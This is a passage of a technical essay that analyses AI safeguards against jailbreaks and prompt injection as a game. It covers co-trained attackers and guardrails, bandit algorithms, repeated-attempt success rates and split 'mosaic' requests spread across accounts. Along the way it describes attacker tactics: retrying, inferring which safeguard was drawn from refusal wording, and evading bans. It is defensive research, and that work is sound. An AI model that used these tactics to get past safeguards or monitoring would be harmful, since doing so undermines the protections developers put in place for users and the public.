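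Averaged over all the attackers, the attack success rate was 51.0% against the first guardrail, 36.5% against the second and 32.7% against the third. For the last two guardrails it stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. That looks like convergence, but each new attacker still gained on the guardrail it had trained against:

| Guardrail | Previous attacker | New attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second | 35.9% | 37.5% |
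| Third | 31.2% | 35.9% |
| Fourth | 37.5% | 39.1% |

These gains are tiny, about one, three and one of the 65 pairs, and could be due to chance. They also come from one training run tested on its own training data. No attacker was best against every guardrail. The third attacker did best against the first three guardrails, the second attacker against the fourth guardrail, and the fourth attacker against the fifth. A developer who tested only with the newest attacker would have underestimated the worst case for most of the guardrails.

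Man and colleagues guard against this by keeping every old attacker and guardrail. Before each round of training, they solve the table of attackers against guardrails, as in the double oracle method, and use the solution to pick opponents. When they trained only against the latest opponent, attack success in a separate test rose from 31.1% to 36.2%. They used mixtures only for training and chose the third guardrail for deployment because it had the lowest average and worst-case attack success.

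With a stronger model running the guardrail, FORK cut average attack success across three agents from 78.4% to 14.1% on 474 new scenarios in which an outsider tried to misdirect the agent. On 203 others, in which the user was the attacker, attack success fell from 62.5% to 27.5%. The wording of refusals also affects the results, so anyone building a loss table for such a system has to treat it as part of the safeguard policy. In the training set-up, a guardrail with no learned lessons let through 30.3% of attacks when it gave a fixed refusal and 39.3% when it gave reasons. The trained guardrail gave reasons and let through 31.1%, while allowing the agent to complete more of the legitimate tasks.

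OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the same idea on a much larger scale. GPT-Red is a model trained to find prompt injections, using as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. It trained against varied defenders that were learning at the same time. In a replica of an earlier contest, it found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. After GPT-Red's training ended, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's direct injections succeed against the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.05% of the time.

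This is a large improvement against a strong attacker, but GPT-Red had stopped learning before GPT-5.6 trained on its attacks. The 0.05% is the loss in only one column of the table, and measuring the worst case would require an attacker that has trained against GPT-5.6. OpenAI doesn't claim to have reached an equilibrium, and reports that scaling up the training kept revealing new threats to existing models.

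To test for an equilibrium, a developer would freeze the defender and run a new search for attacks against it, preferably with different methods and more computing than the training used. If the new search does much better than the training attacker, the attacker and defender weren't at equilibrium. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that they were, but how much depends on how good the new search is.

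### Changing the probabilities in live service

Hedge can also run on real requests, with each attack as one round. The regret bound then applies to the developer's actual losses. With eight safeguards and a million attacks, regret is at most √(2 × 1,000,000 × ln 8), or about 2,039. If each loss is a breach, the developer should expect at most that many more breaches than the best single safeguard would have allowed against the same attacks.

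This guarantee needs no list of attacks, because whatever attackers send becomes part of the sequence. But it is weaker than it sounds, because zero regret can still mean many breaches. If everyone used attack 3, which beats both A and B 90% of the time, the developer would suffer about 900,000 breaches with no regret. The extra 2,039 breaches also really happen, possibly all near the beginning, whereas in an advance calculation the losses during learning are only simulated. An average of 0.002 extra breaches per attack is acceptable when a breach lets through spam, but not when it gives someone help with a chemical weapon.

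The bound also assumes that the developer learns how every safeguard would have done on every attack. The developer can do this for filters that only read text by running a known attack through all of them later. But when safeguards change the model's behaviour, the developer may see only the result for the one that was drawn.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, adapted hedge to this limited feedback. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, who sees only what the chosen machine pays. Their algorithm, Exp3, makes two changes:

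- It gives every option a small extra chance, so that none goes untested for long.
- It divides the observed reward by the probability of having drawn that option, and counts zero for the others.

Take a safeguard with a 10% chance of being drawn and a reward of 0.8 (1 minus its loss). Exp3 records 8 when it draws that safeguard and 0 when it doesn't, which averages 0.8. The estimates are right on average but jump around, so learning takes longer. With K options, regret is at most 2.63√(TK ln K). These are the numbers of attacks needed to bring the average regret down to 0.05:

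| Safeguard policies | Every safeguard's result known | Only the drawn one's result known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1,664 | About 46,000 |
| 255 | 4,434 | About 3.9 million |

The 255 policies are the possible combinations of eight filters. Adding options increases regret only slightly for hedge, where only ln K appears in the bound, but much more here. No algorithm can do much better, because Auer and colleagues prove that regret on the order of √(KT) is unavoidable. They also show that a player who knows only the number of rows in a zero-sum game and the range of the losses can still approach the game's value, so a developer could in principle start with an empty loss table.

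The best single safeguard is a poor standard if attacks change over time. Auer and colleagues also bound regret against a player who switches to the best option up to a fixed number of times. With eight safeguards, a million attacks and ten periods, where the best safeguard changes from each period to the next, that bound is roughly nine times as large as the bound against the best single safeguard.

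### Breaches that nobody notices

Exp3 needs the true loss for the safeguard it drew, but a successful jailbreak often looks like an ordinary conversation, since the system would have blocked an attack it detected. An undetected breach is therefore recorded as a loss of zero.

If developers later discover the same share of breaches for every safeguard, the recorded losses keep the safeguards in the same order and the algorithm only learns more slowly. If the shares differ, the algorithm can favour the wrong safeguard. Suppose every attacker uses attack 1, which beats A 10% of the time and B 50% of the time. If the developer eventually learns of every breach of A but only a tenth of the breaches of B, the recorded losses are 0.10 for A and 0.05 for B. The algorithm will shift weight towards B, even though B fails five times as often as A, and more data will shift the weight further.

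A developer can correct this by thoroughly auditing a random sample of conversations, whichever safeguard handled them, and learning only from that sample. Auditing 1% of conversations makes the regret bound ten times as large, so eight safeguards need about 4.6 million attacks to reach an average regret of 0.05. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the developer needs 46 billion requests and 460 million audits. The auditors also have to recognise the breaches that the safeguards missed. Running Exp3 on rare, severe attacks is therefore unrealistic for almost any developer. Developers would do better to add each confirmed breach to the table as a new column, test it against every safeguard and solve the table again.

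Training in simulation avoids the problem. FORK's training used a program that checked whether the harmful action had taken effect, so the guardrail could learn from every breach. PROTECTED is a method for simulated robots whose observations an attacker distorts. It first trains a small set of policies, then uses a bandit algorithm to choose among them while the robot is operating. It also avoids the problem, because the robot's score directly measures how well the chosen policy did.

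Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, tested live updating on language models. Their defence is a small model that rewrites each prompt before the main model sees it. The small model keeps learning during use, which changes the safeguard itself rather than the probability of drawing it. They report average attack success rates, as judged by Llama Guard, over the attacks they tried, four on GPT-4o mini and five on the other models.

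| Main model | No defence | Rewriting, no live updates | Rewriting with live updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 43% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94% | 55% | 32% |

Live updating clearly helped against these attacks, which work by gradually revising prompts that the model has refused. Answers to harmless prompts got very slightly worse with the updates but were still better than without any rewriting.

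When the main model's output contains one of 208 refusal phrases, the system treats the prompt as harmful and trains the rewriter to get similar prompts refused. The output from a successful attack contains no refusal, so the system learns nothing from it. It learns from attacks that were refused, which works as long as an attacker fails several times before succeeding.

The system also learns from false refusals as though they were attacks. Kaneko and colleagues limit the damage by mixing in labelled examples of harmless prompts and keeping the rewriter close to its original state. But about a third of the prompts in their test set were harmful. In a service where one request in 10,000 is an attack, even a false refusal rate of 0.05% produces five false refusals for every attack, so most of the prompts the system learned to refuse would be harmless. An attacker who knew about the updates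 could also try to steer them.

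## Attackers who retry, learn and spread an attack over many requests

The value of the game limits the expected loss from one attempt. That limit may be enough for a developer fighting spam, because the damage grows with the number of messages that get through. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one breach and can try again after every failure. In the running example, the best mixture keeps the chance of a breach at 0.367 per attempt, but an attacker with five attempts succeeds with probability 0.898.

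### From one attempt to many

Suppose the system makes a fresh, hidden draw for every attempt. Whatever the attacker has tried before, the next attempt fails with probability at least 1 − v, where v is the value of the game. The chance that k attempts all fail is then at least (1 − v)^k, so the chance of at least one breach is at most

1 − (1 − v)^k.

With v = 0.367 and k = 5, this is 1 − 0.633⁵ = 0.898. No schedule of A and B would lower it, because an attacker who uses the best mixture of attacks 1 and 2 for each attempt has a 0.367 chance against either safeguard, and so a 0.898 chance of at least one success in five attempts.

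The derivation assumes that after a run of failures, the next attempt still has at most a v chance of success. Redrawing the safeguard at random for each attempt prevents the choice of safeguard from violating this assumption, but attempts can depend on each other in other ways. Suppose two attacks each work on half of all harmful goals, but on opposite halves. The formula gives a 0.75 chance of success in two attempts, but an attacker who tries both attacks always succeeds. Without assuming independence, the only limit on the chance that at least one of k attacks fixed in advance succeeds is k × v.

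Even a small ε adds up over repeated attempts. If the value of the game is 0 and ε is 0.01, an epsilon-minimax mixture may still allow a breach in 1% of attempts, which gives a 63% chance of at least one breach over 100 attempts. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a rate of about 0.05% per attempt. If one breach is enough to cause the damage, for example because the attacker can publish the answer, k must include everyone's attempts.

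### How success grows with repeated tries

The formula gives every harmful goal the same chance of success, but some goals are much harder to reach than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the chance vary from goal to goal according to a Beta distribution, a family of curves with two parameters, α and β. After N tries, the share of goals the attacker hasn't reached is roughly proportional to N^(−α). The table below uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, the values in one of the paper's simulations.

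| Tries per goal | Same chance for every goal | Chances vary between goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 73.6% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 89.4% |

An attacker who retries reaches the easy goals early and then makes slow progress on the hard ones. Feng and colleagues measured 100 tries per goal and used the results to predict success after 1,000, with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the 15th. A loss table of single-try success rates could therefore produce a mixture of safeguards that prioritises the wrong attack.

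Extrapolating much further would be risky, because *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law like this one. The measured success rate also depends on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed on 100% of goals when the check looked only for refusal phrases. The figure fell to 50% with a language-model judge and 42% in an informal manual review, which is still high for repetition alone.

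The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat report prompt injection results for two older Anthropic models, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has newer ones. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the single-try rate.

| Model | One try | Number of tries | Measured success | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
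| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The measured success rate is below the formula's prediction in every row, probably because some scenarios resist nearly every attack. The tests differ, so the rows don't measure progress from one model to the next. On the benchmark in the last two rows, though, the best model from another developer had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 tries, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. That benchmark replays 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models, so it doesn't show what an attacker could do by studying Fable 5.1.

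Retrying doesn't always work. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding setting. Simon Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed an agent running on the same model to try to make it leak a secret, and all 6,000 attempts failed. If those attempts were independent, the breach rate would be below about 0.05%, but attempts that use similar tricks provide much less evidence than 6,000 independent ones.

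### A fresh draw each time or one draw per user

A system can draw a safeguard at random for each attempt, or draw one for each user and keep it. The choice matters if an attacker makes five attempts, but not if they make only one and the draw stays hidden.

| How the system chooses | One attempt | Five attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh hidden draw for each attempt | 0.367 | 0.898 |
| One hidden draw per user | 0.367 | 0.925 |
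| Always B | 0.5 | 0.969 |
| One draw per user, known to the attacker | 0.567 | 0.978 |

If each user's safeguard is drawn once and kept hidden, the attacker's best fixed sequence of five attempts uses attack 1 three times and attack 2 twice. All five attempts fail with probability 0.9³ × 0.3² = 0.066 if the user has A, and 0.5³ × 0.8² = 0.08 if the user has B. A is drawn with probability one third and B with probability two thirds, so the overall probability that all five fail is 0.075, and the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 0.925.

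The attacker gains because a failure is evidence of which safeguard the user has. Attack 1 usually fails against A, so one failure raises the probability that the user has A from 33% to 47%. Attack 2 then has a 44% chance of success, compared with 37% if the system had drawn again.

An attacker who knows which safeguard was drawn always uses the better attack against it, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1/3 × (1 − 0.3⁵) + 2/3 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 0.978. Both this and the 0.567 for a single attempt are higher than the corresponding chances against B alone, so a developer who can't keep the draw secret should use B every time.

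Keeping each user's draw fixed does help against people who have only one attack, such as someone who pastes the same published prompt again and again. It cuts the chance of success in five tries of attack 2 from 0.90 to 0.78, because two thirds of users face B on every try (see the section on loss tables). This benefit doesn't extend to attackers with several attacks to choose from, and those who can open new accounts can get new draws.

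Fresh draws also have a weakness if attackers can see each draw before they attack. They can wait until A is drawn and then use attack 2, which succeeds at least once in five attempts with probability 0.998.

### Fewer retries and fewer clues

Rate limits reduce k directly. The effect of account bans depends on how often the developer notices failed attempts. Suppose the developer detects each failure with probability d and bans the attacker at once, and that the attacker otherwise keeps trying indefinitely. If each attempt succeeds with probability v, the chance of an eventual breach is

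v / (v + d(1 − v)).

With d = 0.5, an attacker eventually succeeds 54% of the time if the breach rate per attempt is 0.367, but only 2% of the time if it is 0.01. Bans therefore help most when safeguards are already strong. But an attacker with ten accounts would raise the 2% to 18%.

The risk of banning harmless users limits how strict bans can be. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused 0.05% of live traffic. If such refusals fall at random on harmless requests, someone who sends 1,000 of them has a 39% chance of at least one refusal. Banning a user only after three refusals in 100 requests would ban about one harmless user in 50,000, but it would also let an attacker fail twice without being banned. Real refusals don't fall at random, though, and a toxicology student would get far more of them than most people.

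Anthropic argues that real attackers can't retry as freely as its testers, because repeated attempts make detection more likely. That seems right for someone working by hand, but it may be less true of attackers with AI agents. The system card describes a simulated influence campaign in which the environment banned accounts and limited posting rates. A version of Claude Mythos 5.1 with reduced harmlessness training scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios. The scores cover the whole campaign rather than specifically how the model handled bans, so they are only weak evidence that an agent could keep replacing banned accounts.

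Refusal messages can also reveal which safeguard was drawn. Suppose the system keeps one draw per user, and A and B word their refusals differently. The attacker starts with attack 1. If it fails, the attacker can identify the safeguard from the wording and use the better attack against it for the other four attempts. The chance of success over five attempts is then 0.977, almost the same as if the attacker had known the draw from the start. Every safeguard should therefore refuse in the same words and after the same delay. Detailed reasons for a refusal can help attackers even when there is no draw to hide, as Man and colleagues found with their guardrail.

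Users may object to secrecy. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to weaken the model's help with some work on frontier AI development without telling the user. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that the company reversed this within 48 hours after a strong negative reaction, and that users can now see whenever a classifier passes their request to an older model. A uniform refusal is less secretive than the original plan, because the user learns that the system blocked the request, though not which safeguard did it. A visible switch to another model can help the user work out which safeguard acted, if only some of the safeguards in the mixture switch models.

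### Regret when attackers respond

The previous section measured live weight updates by regret, which compares the developer's loss with that of the best single safeguard against the same attacks. This comparison is odd if attackers respond to the safeguards they meet, because they would have chosen different attacks against a different safeguard.

Suppose attackers always use whatever works best against yesterday's safeguard, and the developer always uses A. The attackers keep using attack 2, and the developer loses 0.7 per attempt. Against those same attacks, the developer would have lost only 0.2 per attempt with B, so the regret is 0.5 per attempt. But if the developer had always used B, the attackers would have used attack 1, and the developer would have lost 0.5 per attempt. Choosing A over B therefore increased the developer's loss by 0.2 per attempt.

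Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret, which accounts for how the adversary would have responded to different choices. The loss in round t, written f(x₁, …, xₜ), can depend on every choice so far. Ordinary regret compares this with f(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y), as if the player had switched to option y while the adversary kept responding to the original choices. Policy regret compares it with f(y, …, y), the loss if the player had used y from the beginning and the adversary had responded to that.

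Ordinary regret can also understate how badly a developer chose. Imagine a safeguard whose explanations of its refusals teach attackers to beat every safeguard 90% of the time. A developer who always used it would have no ordinary regret, because the other safeguards would also have lost 0.9 per attempt to those attackers. If always using a safeguard that explained less would have kept the loss at 0.4, the policy regret is 0.5 per attempt. Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that an algorithm can achieve low ordinary regret simply by making its competitors look bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also treats ordinary regret as having no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary.

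No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Any algorithm picks some option y in the first round with a probability p above zero. The adversary causes no loss in that round. If the algorithm picked y, the adversary makes every option lose 1 in every later round, and otherwise no option ever loses anything. The algorithm's expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), whereas using any other option throughout would have led to no loss. Ordinary regret is zero, because all the options lose the same amount in each round.

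With eight safeguards, the algorithm must pick at least one of them first with probability 1/8 or more, so the adversary can cause a loss in an eighth of all later rounds on average. In practice, that safeguard might be one whose first refusal leaks information that helps attackers from then on.

The result is better if the adversary remembers only the last m rounds. The algorithm then keeps each choice for a batch of τ (tau) rounds, with τ greater than m, and updates only at the end, using the average loss over the batch. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary is responding only to the current choice. If the original algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), its policy regret over T rounds is at most

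τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Exp3 uses only the result of the safeguard it drew, and its bound grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T. With eight safeguards and attackers who remember the last ten attempts, bringing the bound down to an average of 0.05 per attack takes over 60 million attacks, compared with about 46,000 for ordinary regret. Real attackers may have much longer memories, since a published jailbreak remains useful until the developer fixes the weakness.

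### Why the bound for a fixed table survives

A mixture computed in advance from a fixed table doesn't have this problem, because its guarantee involves no comparison with what attackers would otherwise have done. Before each attempt, the attacker may use everything learned so far to choose an attack, but that attack is still a column of the table, or a mixture of columns, and the new safeguard is drawn independently of the past. The expected loss is therefore at most v + ε on every attempt, and at most (v + ε) × T over T attempts.

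Ordinary regret is also still useful when the table is fixed. As in the proof for hedge, the best single safeguard loses at most v on average against whatever attacks people used, so the developer's average loss is at most v plus the average regret. For hedge with eight safeguards and a million attacks, this bound is v + 0.002.

The bound for a fixed table doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because it requires the loss on each attempt to depend only on the current safeguard and the current attack. In the impossibility proof, the first choice changes all the later losses, so no fixed table of single rounds can describe the game. The bound also fails when a conversation carries something over from one message to the next.

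### Attacks split into harmless-looking requests

An attacker can divide a harmful goal among several requests that each look harmless. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls these mosaic attacks and analyses them as a game over whole conversations.

The game has a fixed number of turns and a finite list of possible messages and replies, and one of the replies is a refusal. The attacker has a hidden goal, sees the whole conversation, and wins if the finished conversation is harmful. A harmless user may send some of the same messages. The safeguard might see just the current message, a few recent ones, a running summary, or the whole conversation.

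A complete plan for the attacker specifies the next message after every possible conversation so far, and one for the safeguard specifies a reply to everything it might observe. There are finitely many plans, so the game can be written as a finite table with the safeguard's plans as rows and the attacker's as columns, and the minimax theorem shows that it has a value. A mixture here randomises over complete plans, for example by drawing one safeguard for the whole conversation or drawing again for every message.

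La Malfa and colleagues prove that a safeguard that receives only the current message can't always be both perfectly safe and useful. The same message can appear in two conversations, one where answering it helps a harmless user and another where answering it completes an attacker's harmful goal. The safeguard can't distinguish the two conversations, so it answers with the same probability p in both, and the attacker succeeds with probability at least p. Perfect safety requires p = 0, so the safeguard must also refuse the harmless user.

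Showing the safeguard a fixed number of recent messages doesn't solve the problem. If two conversations differ only in the first message, and the safeguard is no longer shown that message by the last turn, the same proof applies. La Malfa and colleagues show the safeguard only the user's recent messages, because a safeguard that could read its own replies might use them to store information for later turns.

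The safeguard needs a running record, called a watchman. If the record always distinguishes conversations that are safe to continue from those that aren't, the safeguard can refuse in the unsafe ones and answer in the rest. This prevents breaches and still gives some useful answers under further assumptions, mainly that refusing throughout is safe and that harmless users don't need answers at unsafe points.

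The record may need exponentially many states. Suppose a harmful goal has m pieces that the attacker can request in any order. The record must distinguish every possible set of pieces requested so far. If two different sets shared a state, the attacker could request the pieces missing from one of them, which would complete the goal in one conversation but not in the other. There are 2^m sets, or about a million for 20 pieces. The record is still easy to store, because it needs only one bit per piece, or 20 bits in this example.

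Recognising the pieces is harder. If the safeguard keeps N items and can only test whether a particular combination of them is harmful, it may have to check all 2^N combinations, which is over a billion for 30 items. This worst case assumes that adding an item can make a harmful combination harmless. If extra information never does this, which seems closer to the truth, a single check of all the items together is enough. That check still has to be accurate on a long, mostly innocent record.

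If the safeguard misses an unsafe point with probability at most δ on each turn, the chance of a breach over N turns is at most Nδ. A miss rate of 0.1% therefore allows up to a 5% chance of a breach over 50 turns. The bound δ is for the conversation that the safeguard handles worst, because an attacker will look for that one. A low average miss rate in tests doesn't show that the worst-case rate is also low.

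La Malfa and colleagues also trained attackers and defenders against each other on three models. The attack success rates below are for 100 harmful goals held out of training, with each trained side facing an untrained opponent.

| Model | Neither side trained | Trained attacker | Trained defender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 17.0% | 29.0% | 7.7% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 63.0% | 74.3% | 48.5% |
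| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.5% | 17.3% | 4.6% |

Training helped the defenders, but the Gemma defender still failed on almost half the goals, and on another test set its refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.1% to 10.6%. The judge for Qwen and Gemma was another copy of the model under test, so the exact rates are uncertain. Some goals are also unsuitable for splitting. A model found a split that preserved the original intent for 38.8% of about 40,000 harmful goals from another collection, as judged by a second model.

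Attackers can also spread the pieces over several accounts. La Malfa and colleagues prove that attackers who coordinate fully are equivalent to one attacker if the safeguard sees all their messages in a single record. A safeguard that keeps a separate record for each account is worse off, because each record may contain only one harmless piece. To detect the attack, the developer has to link the accounts, which is difficult and intrudes on other users' privacy.

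### Tables of whole interactions

The loss table covers retries, learning and split requests only if each row is a policy for the whole interaction and each column is a complete plan of attack. A row must specify how long a draw lasts, what information the safeguard keeps, what a refusal looks like and when the system bans an account. The loss is the chance that the interaction ends in a breach, so the five-attempt version of the running example has a value of 0.898 instead of 0.367.

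Such a table is vastly larger. Suppose there are ten possible messages and the system can only answer or refuse. For a single message, the table has ten columns and 1,024 rows, one row for each way of deciding which messages to answer. With three messages, the attacker chooses a first message, a second for each of the two possible replies, and a third for each of the four possible pairs of replies. Those seven choices give ten million columns. A safeguard that remembers everything has 1,110 decisions to make, which gives more than 10^334 rows. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model jailbreaking as a similar game and conclude that solving it in full is computationally intractable. They give an example of why judging replies one at a time can mislead: a reply that steers the user towards a safer topic avoids an immediate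 breach but gives the attacker material for the next message.

A developer doesn't have to consider every row. Hedge works just as well on eight complete interaction policies as on eight filters, and the number of rounds it needs doesn't depend on the number of columns. But the worst-case search now has to find the most damaging plan for a whole conversation or a group of accounts. Testing also takes more work, because each trial is now a complete interaction with all its retries, and by the earlier calculation, measuring one cell to within two percentage points can take 10,891 trials.
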